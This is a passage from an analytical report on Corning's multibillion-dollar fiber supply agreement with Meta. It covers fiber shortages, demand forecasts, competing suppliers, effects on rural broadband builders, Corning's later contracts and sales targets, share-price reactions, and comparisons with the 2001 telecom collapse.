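The main bottleneck is the glass blank. National Business Daily's *光棒个别类型较年初涨价逾五倍 供应紧缺或将延续至2027年* (2026) reported in June that blanks for bend-resistant fiber had risen from 22–30 yuan to 160 yuan per kilometer of fiber. A comparison with the fiber prices in Guangzhou Daily suggests that blanks account for roughly two-thirds of the increase in the price of fiber.

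Weeks may have been thinking of nominal capacity. Ali writes that the world can seem to have enough blank capacity, especially in China, but only if one counts plants that owners have shut down. Restarting those takes months. Weeks also had a reason to separate the two markets, because investors value Corning more highly if customers want its inventions than if all fiber is scarce.

AI and military drones both contribute to the shortage. Some drones unwind a fiber behind them as they fly, so an enemy cannot jam their control signal. American Ceramic Society's *Data centers and drone warfare fiber optics* calls these drones the main driver of the price surge, while Guangzhou Daily attributes it mostly to data centers. Patidar names both as causes of the demand for bend-resistant fiber in China but does not estimate their shares. Whatever their share, drones add to the competition Meta's suppliers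 face for the same glass.

### What waiting could have cost

In October 2025, when Corning already seemed to be counting on Meta's business, most of the price increase was still to come. But CRU's outlook that November described the United States as facing "impending shortages", according to Ali's *Optical fibre and cable Top ten industry shifts in 2025*. Meta therefore probably acted on a forecast of scarcity rather than in response to high prices. It may also have saved money, but only if the contract limits price increases.

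Avoiding delay probably mattered more to Meta than getting a good price. If 100,000 GPUs cost $30,000 each and last five years, leaving them idle for a month wastes about $50 million of their useful life. They would need 320,000 miles of fiber at 3.2 miles per GPU, the ratio implied by Weeks's Louisiana figure. That much bare fiber costs about $18 million at the Chinese price of $34 per kilometer, so a month's delay would cost nearly three times as much as the fiber.

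The GPU price and lifetime are assumptions, finished cable costs more than bare fiber, and Meta could postpone some GPU deliveries if it knew the cable would be late. Even so, the example helps explain Balla's finding that hyperscalers are much less sensitive to fiber prices than telecom companies are.

### The forecast of 214 million fiber miles

The most widely quoted forecast of US demand is in *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025), which the Fiber Broadband Association, a trade group, commissioned from the research firm RVA. It predicts that long-distance fiber and links to data centers will grow from 159 million fiber miles in 2024 to 373 million in 2029. The forecast leaves out fiber inside data centers, so it may not include most of Meta's order.

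RVA started with an estimated 95,000 miles of routes. It assumed an average of 3.5 companies on each route and three conduits per company, with cable in 40% of the conduits and 400 strands in each occupied one. Multiplying these gives the 159 million. It then added four kinds of construction:

| New construction, 2025–2029 | Conduit miles | Added strands | Million fiber miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable in empty conduits on existing routes | 39,900 | 1,728 | 68.9 |
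| Denser cable in place of old cable | 29,925 | 1,328 | 39.7 |
| Links to 573 new data centers | 76,581 | 864 | 66.2 |
| New long-distance routes | 22,275 | 1,728 | 38.5 |
| Total | | | 213.3 |

RVA acknowledges that exact data for these inputs does not exist, and small changes in them greatly affect the total. The first line assumes that companies will fill another 4% of all conduits on existing routes. At 5%, the total would rise by 17 million fiber miles. If the links to new data centers used 1,728 strands instead of 864, the total would rise by 66 million.

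The distances are uncertain too. RVA used AI to estimate how far a new data center would be from three connection points, assuming the points were scattered at random across the country. The estimate was about 100 miles of new route per data center. Some network companies reported figures that implied 150 to 200 miles, and RVA settled on 135.

The association represents an industry that benefits from more fiber construction, and it uses the forecast to argue for easier permits, access to public land and favorable tax treatment. It therefore has a reason to prefer a high number, but the forecast is easy to test because RVA published its assumptions. The forecast is believable about the direction but is weak evidence for the precise total.

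*A Commitment to BEAD* (Bolick, Jacobi and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement by executives of AFL, Corning, Lightera and Prysmian, puts current US production at about 135 million fiber kilometers a year. RVA's forecast averages 43 million fiber miles (69 million kilometers) a year, about half of that output. By 2029, RVA expects nearly 60 million miles a year, more than 70% of current output. Data center interiors, home broadband and all other uses would need fiber as well.

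### Other makers and their new factories

Meta had several possible suppliers, but few of their expansions could help a buyer soon. Corning has 19.5% of the world market and four Chinese companies together have nearly half, according to JRJ's *光大证券：AI算力的数据神经 光纤产业迎来供需重构与价值突围* (2026), which summarizes research by the brokerage Everbright Securities.

Prysmian, an Italian cable company, broke ground on an expansion of its plant in Claremont, North Carolina, on September 10, 2026. Eastwood (2026), in *Groundbreaking Held For Large Expansion At Prysmian*, reports that the company will spend more than $1 billion, create more than 385 jobs and add about 900,000 square feet. The project includes a glass factory, more cable production and a larger research center, and Prysmian expects to finish by 2030.

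Broadband Breakfast's *How Corning is Making Fiber Available for BEAD Winners* (2026) instead describes the $1 billion as an expansion of four facilities. The state's announcement and Eastwood's report from the groundbreaking both say the money is for Claremont, so the Claremont account is more likely to be right. The four facilities could be parts of the Claremont site.

| Maker | Expansion | Timing |
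|---|---|---|
| Corning | Cable in Hickory, fiber in Wilmington | Hickory probably opens in 2027 |
| Prysmian | Glass and cable in Claremont | Complete by 2030 |
| Fujikura | ¥300 billion in Japan and the US, for up to three times current capacity | Schedule and split between countries unclear |
| Lightera | Second plant at a site in Japan, for cables with up to 13,824 fibers | Opened by February 2026 |
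| Chinese makers | More glass blanks and specialty fiber | New blank capacity from late 2027 to 2028 |

Guangzhou Daily reports that a factory for glass blanks takes 18 to 24 months to build, and that testing, raising output and winning customers' approval usually push the total past two years. A company that decided to expand on the day of the Meta announcement would therefore have little new glass to sell before 2028, when Meta's payments would have about three years left.

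High prices are also attracting companies from other industries. DIGITIMES's *AI computing demand lifts fiber prices and volume* (2026) names Lingyi iTech, Han's Laser and Hoshine among the Chinese entrants. Wen Ku, who chairs the China Communications Standards Association, warned that so much new capacity could bring prices down in two or three years. Hengtong described fiber as hard to get in May, but in August it called the medium-term outlook "more balanced". If they are right, Meta will have gained most from its reservation in the first half of the agreement and may later wish the agreement were shorter.

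### The case for American factories

The Build America, Buy America rules cover projects that receive federal money, such as subsidized rural networks. A company building data centers with its own money can generally use imported fiber, so federal purchasing rules do not explain why Meta said it wanted a domestic supply chain.

Tariffs are a more plausible reason, although the joint release does not mention them. A tariff is a tax on imports, and a government can change the rate during a multiyear contract. Buying from a US factory avoids the tax on finished cable, but not on imported materials or machinery. The direct cost of a tariff would still be modest. At $34 per kilometer, the bare fiber for Louisiana would cost about $440 million, so an illustrative 25% tariff would add $110 million, less than 2% of the agreement's $6 billion ceiling.

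An interruption in supply would be worse. A government can block exports or imports, and a shipment can wait months for a license. Corning's US factories protect Meta from such interruptions better than many rivals' would, because Corning makes its own glass. Balla found that other US cable makers were short of blanks and drawing capacity and were buying bare fiber from India, Japan and China. A trade dispute could therefore stop their production even though they make their cable in the US.

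American-made fiber also depends on foreign materials. Fiber makers add germanium to the core, and China produces 60% of the world's supply, according to *The Germanium Chokepoint* by Introl, which sells data center services. Introl writes that China suspended its ban on germanium exports to the United States only until November 27, 2026, and kept its licensing rules in force. Germanium prices have tripled since January 2024.

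However, fiber needs little germanium. The fiber for Louisiana contains roughly 350 metric tons of glass. The core makes up less than two tons of that, and germanium is only part of the core. Even allowing for waste, Corning could store enough germanium for a project of that size. A short ban would therefore be manageable, but a long one would affect every fiber maker that relies on Chinese germanium.

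China was still selling fiber on the world market despite trade barriers. In the first seven months of 2026, the value of its fiber and cable exports rose 351% from a year earlier and their average price rose 204%, according to Guangzhou Daily. These figures imply that the volume grew by nearly half. Foreign customers, including US cable makers, were still willing to buy Chinese fiber, so Meta preferred American supply more for security and political reasons than for lack of alternatives.

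Corning has also begun making connectivity products in Pune, India, and plans a larger plant next door by 2027, according to *Corning starts optical connectivity output in western India* (Hsiao, 2026). Hsiao links the expansion to data center demand, which has so far been strongest in the United States. That makes exports to American customers possible but does not establish where Corning will sell the output. The published terms of the Meta agreement would not prevent Corning from using connectors made in Pune.

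### Buyers without a reservation

When large customers reserve most of a factory's output, everyone else bears more of any shortage. Suppose a plant plans to make 100 reels of cable and has promised 80 of them. If it makes only 95, a 5% shortfall, the customers with contracts still get their 80, while the other customers get 15 instead of 20, a 25% cut.

Large telecom companies have responded by signing their own contracts. AT&T reserved more than $3 billion of Corning's products (Blackman, 2026, *AT&T shores up $3bn fiber supplies with Corning*), and the network builder Zayo has also secured supply (Tomás, 2026, *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies*). Each contract protects its buyer but leaves less supply for the open market.

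Small rural providers have the least protection. Many depend on the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which provides $42.45 billion in federal money and will connect more than 2.5 million rural locations by fiber. Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber Suppliers Say They Can Meet BEAD and AI Demand* (2026) notes that BEAD projects must use American-made fiber. Rural providers therefore cannot switch to imports when US factories are full. Balla found that some US cable makers had given BEAD orders lower priority because data centers were more profitable.

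Delays may hurt these providers more than higher prices do. The price of ordinary fiber in China rose by about $11 per kilometer, which would add roughly $2,600 to each mile of a 144-strand cable. Burying the cable usually costs far more than that per mile. American-made fiber costs more than Chinese fiber, and its price may have risen by a different amount. A crew waiting for cable can miss a construction season or a federal deadline.

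Corning and the three other makers replied in March that they had enough capacity for BEAD and would give its projects priority. In their statement, Bolick and colleagues put BEAD's peak demand at less than 5% of US capacity. That is at most 4.2 million fiber miles a year, about half of what Weeks said Meta's Louisiana site needs.

Their figure shows that BEAD is small compared with the industry, but it doesn't show that anyone has unsold fiber. If other customers have already bought nearly everything, the makers would have to take even 5% from one of them to supply BEAD. Jeff Heynen of the research firm Dell'Oro accepted the 5% estimate and believed that the makers would have products for BEAD. But he said in Fierce Network's *Fiber suppliers pledge support for BEAD deployments* that they would need to spread out deliveries "because they can't manufacture fast enough".

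By August, Corning was timing BEAD shipments to match construction, according to Bob Whitman, a company vice president, so that fiber one builder could use would not sit in another's warehouse. This is a sensible way to share a scarce product if builders' schedules are accurate and the fiber arrives when Corning promises it.

Corning's distinction between ordinary fiber and dense products could also support a stronger defense. Rural networks can use ordinary cable, so new factories for dense data center cable do not necessarily take anything from them. This is true of connectors and much of the cable-making equipment, but it is less convincing for glass, because both kinds of cable need blanks and drawing towers, which are scarce. The difference in cable is also shrinking. Balla reports that major US telecom companies are increasingly considering ribbon cable for their own networks.

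Evidence of harm to rural projects was still limited in 2026, partly because the BEAD program was running late. By mid-March, only 29 of 56 states and territories had signed and returned their final award agreements, and Heynen did not expect significant equipment sales from BEAD until 2027. *AI Buildout Worsening Supply Costs, Permit Worries, ISPs Say* (Neenan, 2026) reported that in August two major broadband providers complained of rising supply costs and slow permits, and feared that AI construction would make both worse.

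Rural builders are also competing with Meta for workers. Kendall (2026), in *AI fiber build-out undermines rural BEAD skills-drive*, reports that Meta and AT&T are hiring thousands of fiber technicians for data center work, which draws skilled people away from BEAD projects. Kendall expects the pressure on BEAD projects to increase in 2027, when many of them should be ready to order cable but most of the new glass factories will still be unfinished.

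## What the agreement adds to Corning's sales, and the contracts that followed

At most, the Meta agreement would add an average of $1.2 billion a year to Corning's sales through 2030, compared with total sales of $16.4 billion in 2025. The agreement matters much more to the part of Corning that sells to data centers.

Corning divides its optical sales into enterprise sales, which go directly to data center operators and other organizations, and carrier sales, which go to telecom companies. In January, Schlesinger told analysts that Corning will count the whole Meta deal as enterprise sales, according to AlphaStreet's *Corning Incorporated (GLW) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). When a telecom company such as Lumen builds a long-distance link between data centers, Corning counts the fiber as a carrier sale, even if a hyperscaler ends up using it.

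Enterprise sales were a little over $3 billion in 2025, and hyperscalers bought about two-thirds of that. Enterprise sales grew about 60%, and Schlesinger said sales to hyperscalers grew almost twice as fast. They therefore more than doubled, from a little under $1 billion in 2024 to about $2 billion. The next table uses these figures and the optical sales total from Converge Digest's *Corning delivers record 2025 results raises Springboard growth targets*.

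| Part of Corning | 2025 sales | $1.2 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to hyperscalers | About $2 billion | 60% |
| All enterprise sales | Just over $3 billion | Just under 40% |
| All optical sales | $6.27 billion | 19% |
| Whole company | $16.4 billion | 7% |

Corning does not publish its sales to Meta. Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at Futurum Equities, told Goldman that the deal would probably double Corning's yearly revenue from Meta, from under $500 million to nearly $1 billion, once the expanded plant is running fully. The starting figure is believable, since Meta would then account for up to a quarter of Corning's sales to hyperscalers before the increase.

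Boloor's estimate is hard to reconcile with the full $6 billion. If Meta bought $0.5 billion in 2026, $0.75 billion in 2027 and $1 billion in each of the next three years, the total would be $4.25 billion. To reach $6 billion after buying $0.5 billion in 2026, Meta would have to buy almost $1.4 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. Either Boloor expected Meta to buy well below the maximum, or the estimate is too low for the later years.

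### How much of the $6 billion is new business

Meta was already a customer, so the agreement will not add the full $1.2 billion a year to Corning's 2025 sales. Some of the $6 billion will pay for cable that Meta would have bought from Corning anyway.

Analysts already assumed that hyperscalers would buy more from Corning each year. On the January call, Joshua Spector of UBS suggested that the agreement might just put part of this expected growth into a contract. If so, the amount it adds to Corning's sales depends on how fast Meta's purchases would have grown without it. The next table assumes that Meta bought $0.5 billion of products in 2025, the top of Boloor's range, and will eventually pay the full $6 billion.

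| Yearly growth without the agreement | Meta's purchases, 2026–2030 | New business from the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 10% | $3.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 20% | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 31% | $6.0 billion | None |

Growth of 31% a year is slower than the recent growth in Corning's sales to hyperscalers, which exceeded 100% in one year. An analyst who already expected sales to Meta to keep growing at even a third of that rate had no reason to raise the forecast when the companies announced the deal.

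The table may understate the agreement's effect because it is based on the assumption that Corning could have made the extra cable anyway. Corning was already short of its dense products, and without Meta's commitment it might have expanded later. Meta might then have gone to a competitor for the cable Corning couldn't make.

Weeks did not directly answer Spector's question about market share. Weeks said the main change was that the whole pie was getting "much bigger", rather than Meta getting a bigger portion, because several other large customers were about to sign similar agreements. Weeks also said that Corning's new products were increasing demand for its goods relative to its competitors', but was not sure how that would turn out.

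### Sales in 2026

Optical sales rose in every quarter after the announcement, and each increase was larger than the last. The figures come from Zhang, Corning's *Form 10-Q* for April to June, and Corning (2026), which reported the first two quarters in the table on April 28.

| Quarter | Optical sales | Change from previous quarter | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $1.70 billion | | +24% |
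| January–March 2026 | $1.85 billion | +9% | +36% |
| April–June 2026 | $2.07 billion | +12% | +32% |
| July–September 2026 | $2.38 billion | +15% | +44% |

Most of this growth has causes other than Meta. Weeks had expected that the capacity dedicated to Meta and similar customers would not affect results until 2027, with the effect growing through 2028. The new Hickory plant contributed nothing to these sales.

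The increase is also too large to come from Meta alone. Enterprise sales grew 84% in the third quarter and reached a rate of $6 billion a year, according to AlphaSense's *Corning Inc Earnings*, a summary of the October earnings call. That is about $1.5 billion in the quarter, up from about $0.8 billion a year earlier. At the agreement's ceiling, Meta would buy an average of $300 million a quarter, and by Boloor's estimate it was already buying up to $125 million. Going from $125 million to $300 million would account for only about a quarter of the increase.

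Corning got most of its 2026 growth from factories it already had. Its capital spending in 2025 was just under $1.3 billion, which Schlesinger said was about equal to depreciation, the yearly loss in value of its existing plants and equipment. So the company was replacing what wore out and adding little. Weeks said Corning usually meets rising demand by improving productivity, and the shift toward newer, more expensive products also raises sales without more factory space.

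Corning's sales of products for generative AI more than doubled in the third quarter, and the company told analysts that these sales grew much faster than the number of GPUs sold. Its revenue per GPU must therefore have risen. Each GPU may have needed more fiber, customers may have chosen more expensive products, or Corning may have charged more for the same ones. Corning has not said how much each contributed, and only the first would mean that data centers were becoming more fiber-intensive.

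The companies published no start date, so some of Meta's purchases in 2026 may already count toward the $6 billion. If so, Corning's sales would already include purchases under the agreement, but the agreement would not have increased those sales much.

Reports differed on whether Corning's companywide third-quarter results met analysts' expectations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Corning Q3 2026* (2026) reported that revenue of $4.86 billion missed the expected $5.03 billion, while Zhang reported that sales of $5.08 billion beat an expected $5.02 billion. The lower figure follows standard accounting rules, and the higher one is core sales, Corning's adjusted measure, which differs mainly because it uses fixed exchange rates. Analysts almost certainly forecast core sales, because Corning uses that measure for its own guidance, so Zhang's comparison is the right one and Corning slightly exceeded expectations.

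Corning's core sales rose 19%, and optical products accounted for about 90% of the increase. Sales of glass for screens and other electronics fell 3%, and the solar business made a small loss. Optical products made up 47% of core sales in the quarter, so Corning's results now depend much more on data centers than when it signed with Meta.

### The contracts that followed

Corning signed at least seven more large agreements in the eight months after the Meta announcement, but did not name every buyer. Lumen also announced in February that it had enlarged its existing contract with Corning for dense cable, which fits two to four times as much fiber into a conduit, according to the transcript *Corning Inc ($GLW) Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

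| Date in 2026 | Buyer | Size | Length | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Meta | Up to $6 billion | Payments through 2030, according to Weeks | Fiber, cable and connectivity products |
| April 28 | Two unnamed hyperscalers | Each similar to Meta's | Similar to Meta's | Products for AI data centers |
| May | Nvidia | Not published | "Long-term" | Connectivity products and fiber |
| June 8 | Amazon | "Multibillion-dollar" | "Multiyear" | Fiber, cable and connectivity products |
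| September 8 | Verizon | "Multibillion-dollar", over 80 million fiber miles | 2027 through 2032 | Fiber |
| July–September | AT&T | Over $3 billion | Long-term | Fiber products |
| July–September | Two unnamed customers | Each worth several billion dollars | Long-term | Not published |

Corning announced the agreements with the two other hyperscalers alongside its first-quarter results. If "similar in size" means a ceiling of about $6 billion each, the three hyperscaler agreements could be worth up to $18 billion in total. Weeks declined to name the customers, saying that Corning lets them decide when to announce decisions about their supply chains. When an analyst asked whether the agreements would require more capacity for drawing fiber, Weeks said that together they would lead Corning to expand all its major optical operations, including fiber. This fits with the later expansion in Wilmington,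 which serves several customers.

Corning's deal with Nvidia is different because Nvidia mainly sells equipment to data center operators. Optics & Photonics News' *Corning and Amazon Strike Multibillion Dollar Deal* describes a long-term partnership to increase Corning's US capacity for optical connectivity products tenfold and expand its US fiber production. Nvidia seems very likely to be the customer that paid the $1.0 billion deposit, in which case its supply agreement runs through 2029. Nvidia could build some of the parts into switches it sells to Meta. Corning would then earn money from Meta's data centers, but those sales would probably not count toward Meta's $6 billion.

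**Amazon.** Like Meta's agreement, the one announced by Corning (2026) covers three kinds of products for US data centers, the same three as Meta's, and involves expanding factories in North Carolina. But the companies gave no dollar figure, not even a maximum, and Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon, Corning Reach Multibillion-Dollar Fiber Deal* (2026) notes that they did not disclose the exact terms.

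The **Verizon** agreement is the only one in the table with a published volume. Eighty million fiber miles over six years is about 13 million a year, or roughly a sixth of what US factories produced in 2026, by the industry's estimate. The total is ten times the amount Weeks gave for Meta's Louisiana site. Verizon wants its fiber network to pass 40 to 50 million homes and businesses, Neenan reports, and has also sought contracts to connect data centers for companies like Amazon and Google. Some of this fiber will therefore carry AI traffic, although Corning will count it as a carrier sale.

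The AT&T agreement also counts toward carrier sales, which grew only 4% in the third quarter. If AT&T and Verizon take most of their fiber from 2027 onward, that growth should speed up.

Zhang reports that Corning signed four agreements in the third quarter, each worth several billion dollars, but names only two of the buyers, Verizon and AT&T. The other two could be hyperscalers, since Schlesinger said in April that Corning was working on more agreements of that kind. Boloor had told Goldman in January that a deal with Microsoft would be no surprise.

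If "multibillion" is taken to mean $2 billion, the minimum, all the agreements except Nvidia's and Amazon's total about $27 billion, and Meta's $6 billion is less than a quarter of that. Over five or six years, the total comes to around $5 billion a year, not far below Corning's entire optical sales in 2025. It is only a rough guide to future sales, because it includes ceilings that customers may never reach and purchases they would have made anyway.

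### Is Amazon one of the two hyperscalers from April?

Amazon is probably one of the two hyperscalers that finalized agreements with Corning by April 28, though neither company has confirmed it. Corning left it to the customers to announce the agreements, and six weeks later Amazon announced one that sounds much like Meta's. This is consistent with Amazon having already signed and waited to announce it.

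Amazon was also a likely candidate before it announced anything. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the three established hyperscalers among the other Hickory customers that CNBC named in January. If the two April buyers were among those three, and each pair was equally likely, Amazon had a two-in-three chance of being one of them.

However, Corning was still negotiating with other hyperscalers in April and could have signed with Amazon in May or June. "Multibillion-dollar" is also too vague to match to a $6 billion ceiling. Because counting Amazon separately could add the same $6 billion twice, it is safer to leave it out of the total for Corning's contracts or to give totals with and without it.

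### How Corning's sales targets changed

Corning's growth plan, Springboard, started from its sales in the last quarter of 2023. Most of the plan's targets are for annualized sales, which are one quarter's sales multiplied by four. Corning originally planned to increase annualized sales from about $13 billion to $21 billion by the end of 2028. It raised the target the day after the Meta announcement, and again at an investor event on May 6.

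| Annualized sales at the end of | Plan before January 2026 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $19 billion | $19.5 billion | $20 billion |
| 2028 | $21 billion | $24 billion | $30 billion |
| 2030 | No target | No target | $40 billion |

These are Corning's internal targets, which assume that its plans mostly work out. Corning also publishes "high-confidence" targets that allow for weak markets, delays and slow adoption of new products. Converge Digest lists these as $27 billion for 2028 and $35 billion for 2030. The internal and high-confidence targets for 2030 differ by $5 billion, which is more than four times the most that Meta would pay per year on average.

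In January, Weeks said the new plan did not yet include everything the other hyperscaler agreements could bring, because Corning had not finished negotiating them. Corning had signed two of them by April, which helps explain why it then raised its 2028 target by another $6 billion. At $1.2 billion a year each, the two agreements could supply at most 40% of that increase, and less if those customers would have bought some of the products anyway. The rest had to come from other sources, including Nvidia, the new photonics business and a larger solar business.

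The target for 2030 depends on much less certain business. The $10 billion goal for photonics could account for up to half of the planned increase from $20 billion to $40 billion, and some of it relies on fiber replacing copper inside racks, a shift that Corning expects to speed up only from 2028. In *Corning Earnings*, a note for the research firm Morningstar, Kerwin (2026) forecasts about $45 billion, more than Corning does. Kerwin expects the additional sales to come from optical links inside racks, but notes that Corning earns nothing today from these links or from co-packaged optics.

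Corning's third-quarter sales were equivalent to $20.3 billion a year, so it reached its 2026 target a quarter early. It forecast core sales of $5.2 billion to $5.3 billion for the fourth quarter, or about $21 billion a year.

### How investors reacted

Corning's shares rose 16% on the day of the Meta announcement. Figures in Miami Herald's *Amazon and Corning Incorporated enter U.S. fiber optics manufacturing agreement* (2026) imply that the shares ended 2025 at about $87. If they were still near that price before the announcement, the rise added roughly $12 billion to Corning's market value. That is twice the $6 billion maximum Meta can pay under the agreement, and nearly ten times the $1.3 billion profit Corning would make on $6 billion of sales at its recent optical margin.

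The agreement alone could not justify such a large increase. Investors probably took it as a sign that other hyperscalers would sign contracts too, as they later did, and that Corning could expand without bearing all the risk.

When Corning announced two of those contracts on April 28, however, its shares fell about 8.9%, according to FN2's *Corning Inc · GLW · FY2026 Q1 · Calendar Q2 2026*. First-quarter sales and profit had both beaten expectations, but Newsquawk's *Corning Inc (GLW) Q1 2026 (USD)* (2026) points to a disappointing second-quarter sales forecast of $4.6 billion, below the $4.63 billion analysts expected. Solar was another disappointment, because Corning was shutting its wafer plant for extended maintenance, which would add $30 million to second-quarter costs.

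Both problems were small. The sales forecast was less than 1% too low, and the shutdown cost about 3.5 cents a share before tax. Corning's profit forecast matched analysts' expectations even with that cost included. A better explanation for the fall is that investors had already counted on the new contracts. Weeks had told them in January that Corning was about to conclude several agreements the size of Meta's, and the shares had risen so much since then that Schlesinger cited the rise as the main reason for higher staff compensation costs. The shares soon recovered, and the later gain was about 25%, according to FN2.

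The Amazon announcement raised the shares another 5.6% on June 8, to $187.54, more than double their price at the start of the year. They peaked in late June and had lost half their value by October 27, according to Kerwin, who thought investors had been too enthusiastic at the peak and were now too pessimistic.

The shares fell another 4% early on October 27, after Corning reported its third-quarter results. Kerwin attributed this to minor complaints about costs and the results relative to forecasts. The Chinese financial site 中金在线's *AI需求强劲难掩非核心业务疲软，康宁(GLW.US)Q3业绩喜忧参半，华尔街称股价上行仍需利润率实质改善* (2026) attributed the fall to a slightly weak fourth-quarter forecast, which it linked to solar and consumer electronics. Zhang reported that the same forecast was better than analysts expected. Both accounts could be right, because investors often hope for better results than analysts publicly forecast.

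中金在线 also mentioned a larger worry that spending on AI infrastructure might not last. This worry explains the long fall since June better than any detail of Corning's results, because its optical sales were growing faster than at any other time that year.

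## What happens if data center construction slows

Corning has been through a collapse in fiber demand before. Telecom companies abruptly cut back on building networks in 2001, and Corning closed plants over the next two years, including some it had recently expanded. It also closed its fiber plant in Concord, which it has since reopened.

### The collapse after 2000

In the late 1990s Corning's fiber business depended on telecom companies building long-distance networks for the internet. By 1999 demand was so strong that several large fiber makers were considering major expansions at the same time, according to the business school case *Corning, Inc* (Besanko, 2003). Corning doubled its capital expenditure in 2000 and planned to spend $2.5 billion in 2001.

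The table's figures come from Corning's annual report for 2002 (Corning 2003), except telecom sales for the first three years, which come from its 2001 report (Corning 2002).

| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | $4.6 billion | $6.9 billion | $6.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Telecom sales | $3.0 billion | $5.2 billion | $4.5 billion | About $1.6 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $0.7 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
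| Net profit or loss | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | −$5.5 billion | −$1.3 billion |
| Employees | 20,400 | 40,400 | 30,300 | 23,200 |

Corning's managers did not foresee the drop in fiber demand in 2001. That spring, they were already cutting jobs in photonics, the business that made optical components. But they still expected to sell 15% to 20% more fiber that year and refused to cut the fiber expansion, according to Light Reading's *Corning* (2001). By early September, the finance chief had seen orders slow suddenly for every kind of fiber, and Corning was cutting about 1,000 fiber jobs, according to *Corning Trims Fiber Operations* (2001). Fiber and cable volume rose about 30% in the first half of the year and fell about 50% in the second. Most of Corning's fiber plants were idle in the fourth quarter.

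In its third-quarter filing, Corning (2001) attributed part of the fall in profit to capacity it had added for growth "which did not materialize". In 2002 it permanently closed fiber plants in Australia and Germany, mothballed its plant in Concord, and abandoned unfinished expansions there and in Oklahoma City.

The factories caused only a small part of the losses. In 2001 Corning wrote off $4.6 billion of goodwill, mostly the premium it had paid for photonics companies during the boom. It wrote down its plants and equipment by about $1.25 billion over two years. Corning's current expansion consists mainly of factories, so a similar fall in demand would probably cost it less this time.

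Recovery took much longer than Corning expected. In early 2002 it forecast that a recovery would begin within about a year, but a year later it had moved the date to 2005. Its optical sales in 2025 were $6.27 billion, just 21% above its telecom sales in 2000, although consumer prices had nearly doubled in between. Adjusted for inflation, sales did not approach their 2000 level until the third quarter of 2026, when they reached an annual rate of $9.5 billion.

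### How far the shares fell

CNBC's January 2026 article, as reposted by Ubirata Online, says that Corning's shares lost "over 90%" of their value. Goldman puts the loss at 99%, from about $100 to $1.

Goldman is right. Corning's annual reports show that its shares fell 99.0%, from a high of $113.11 in the third quarter of 2000 to a low of $1.10 in the fourth quarter of 2002. CNBC's figure is true but badly understates the loss. After a 90% fall, $1,000 invested at the peak would have been worth $100, but it was actually worth about $10 at the low. The shares did not pass their old peak until 2026.

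Goldman also writes that Corning had to lay off half its employees. This is roughly right, since its workforce fell 43% between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002, with some cuts still to come. But the workforce had doubled in 2000, partly through acquisitions, and even after the cuts it was larger than in 1999.

### Then and now

| | 2000–2002 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' finances | Telecom companies struggled to raise money, and several Corning customers filed for bankruptcy | Meta pays for 94% of its capital expenditure from its operations, though some other AI companies borrow heavily |
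| Contract terms | Some major customers canceled or postponed orders | Corning has long-term agreements and mostly non-refundable deposits, but Meta's minimum is secret |
| Unused capacity | Telecom companies had built more network than they needed | Buyers wait over a year for some cable, and makers are adding capacity |
| Customer concentration | Fewer than 10 customers bought over half the output of most Corning businesses | Hyperscalers probably buy at least 40% of Corning's optical products |
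| Corning's capital expenditure | 21% of sales in 2000, 29% in 2001 | About 10% of sales |
| Optical or telecom share of sales | About three-quarters in 2000 | 47% |

The 40% figure for hyperscalers is based on the assumption that they still make up two-thirds of enterprise sales, as they did in 2025. This figure is hard to compare with the older one, but Corning clearly still depends on a small group of buyers.

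Most of the other differences favor Corning. It is expanding more slowly for its size, customers are sharing the cost, and the main buyers are far richer. It also has other businesses to fall back on. Weeks told CNBC that Corning was "built to withstand bad weather", and Meta Marshall, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, agreed that people would still need televisions, phones and cars. According to Zhang, the glass business earned $328 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $532 million for optical products. Zhang also says memory chip prices were holding back demand for devices that use Corning's glass. AI data centers compete for those chips, so a fall in AI spending would probably lower chip prices and help the glass business a little.

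The fiber shortage is weak evidence that Corning would be safe in a slowdown. Fiber was also in great demand in 1999 and 2000, and Corning's volume was still growing fast months before its plants went idle.

### Can Meta keep paying?

At the agreement's ceiling, Meta would pay Corning an average of $1.2 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the $135 billion to $145 billion that Meta plans to spend on capital projects in 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta could afford the fiber in almost any circumstances and would save very little by canceling it. Corning's main risk is that Meta stops building the data centers that would use the fiber.

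Meta's finances are tighter than they were. In the third quarter its operations produced $32.8 billion in cash and it spent $34.9 billion on capital projects, leaving free cash flow at minus $2.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). A year earlier, free cash flow was $10.6 billion. Meta (2026) also reported that its operating margin had halved to 20%, though it would have been about 35% without a $10 billion charge for a legal settlement.

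Even so, Meta could have closed the gap by cutting capital expenditure by only 6%. It can therefore keep building at roughly its present rate from its own cash, provided that its advertising business holds up.

In November 2025 Meta pledged to spend $600 billion in the United States by 2028 on data centers and related infrastructure. If the pledge covered only capital expenditure from 2026 on, and Meta spent $140 billion in 2026, all of it in the United States, it would have to spend $230 billion a year in 2027 and 2028. Meta may also be counting 2025 or other kinds of spending, which would lower that figure. But its operations currently bring in about $130 billion a year, so it would probably still need outside money to meet the pledge.

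Meta is preparing to raise capital. Under all three scenarios shown to its board in May, Meta would need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to advisers' account in a filing described by EconoTimes. The board has approved a new class of non-voting shares that takes effect in January 2027. Meta had not published a spending forecast for 2027 by late October.

It has, however, signed a great many contracts. JRJ's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a Chinese-language article on Meta's October filing, puts its future commitments at about $825 billion:

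| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchases that Meta generally cannot cancel | $454.5 billion |
| Leases on data centers and energy facilities that have not yet begun | $355.7 billion |
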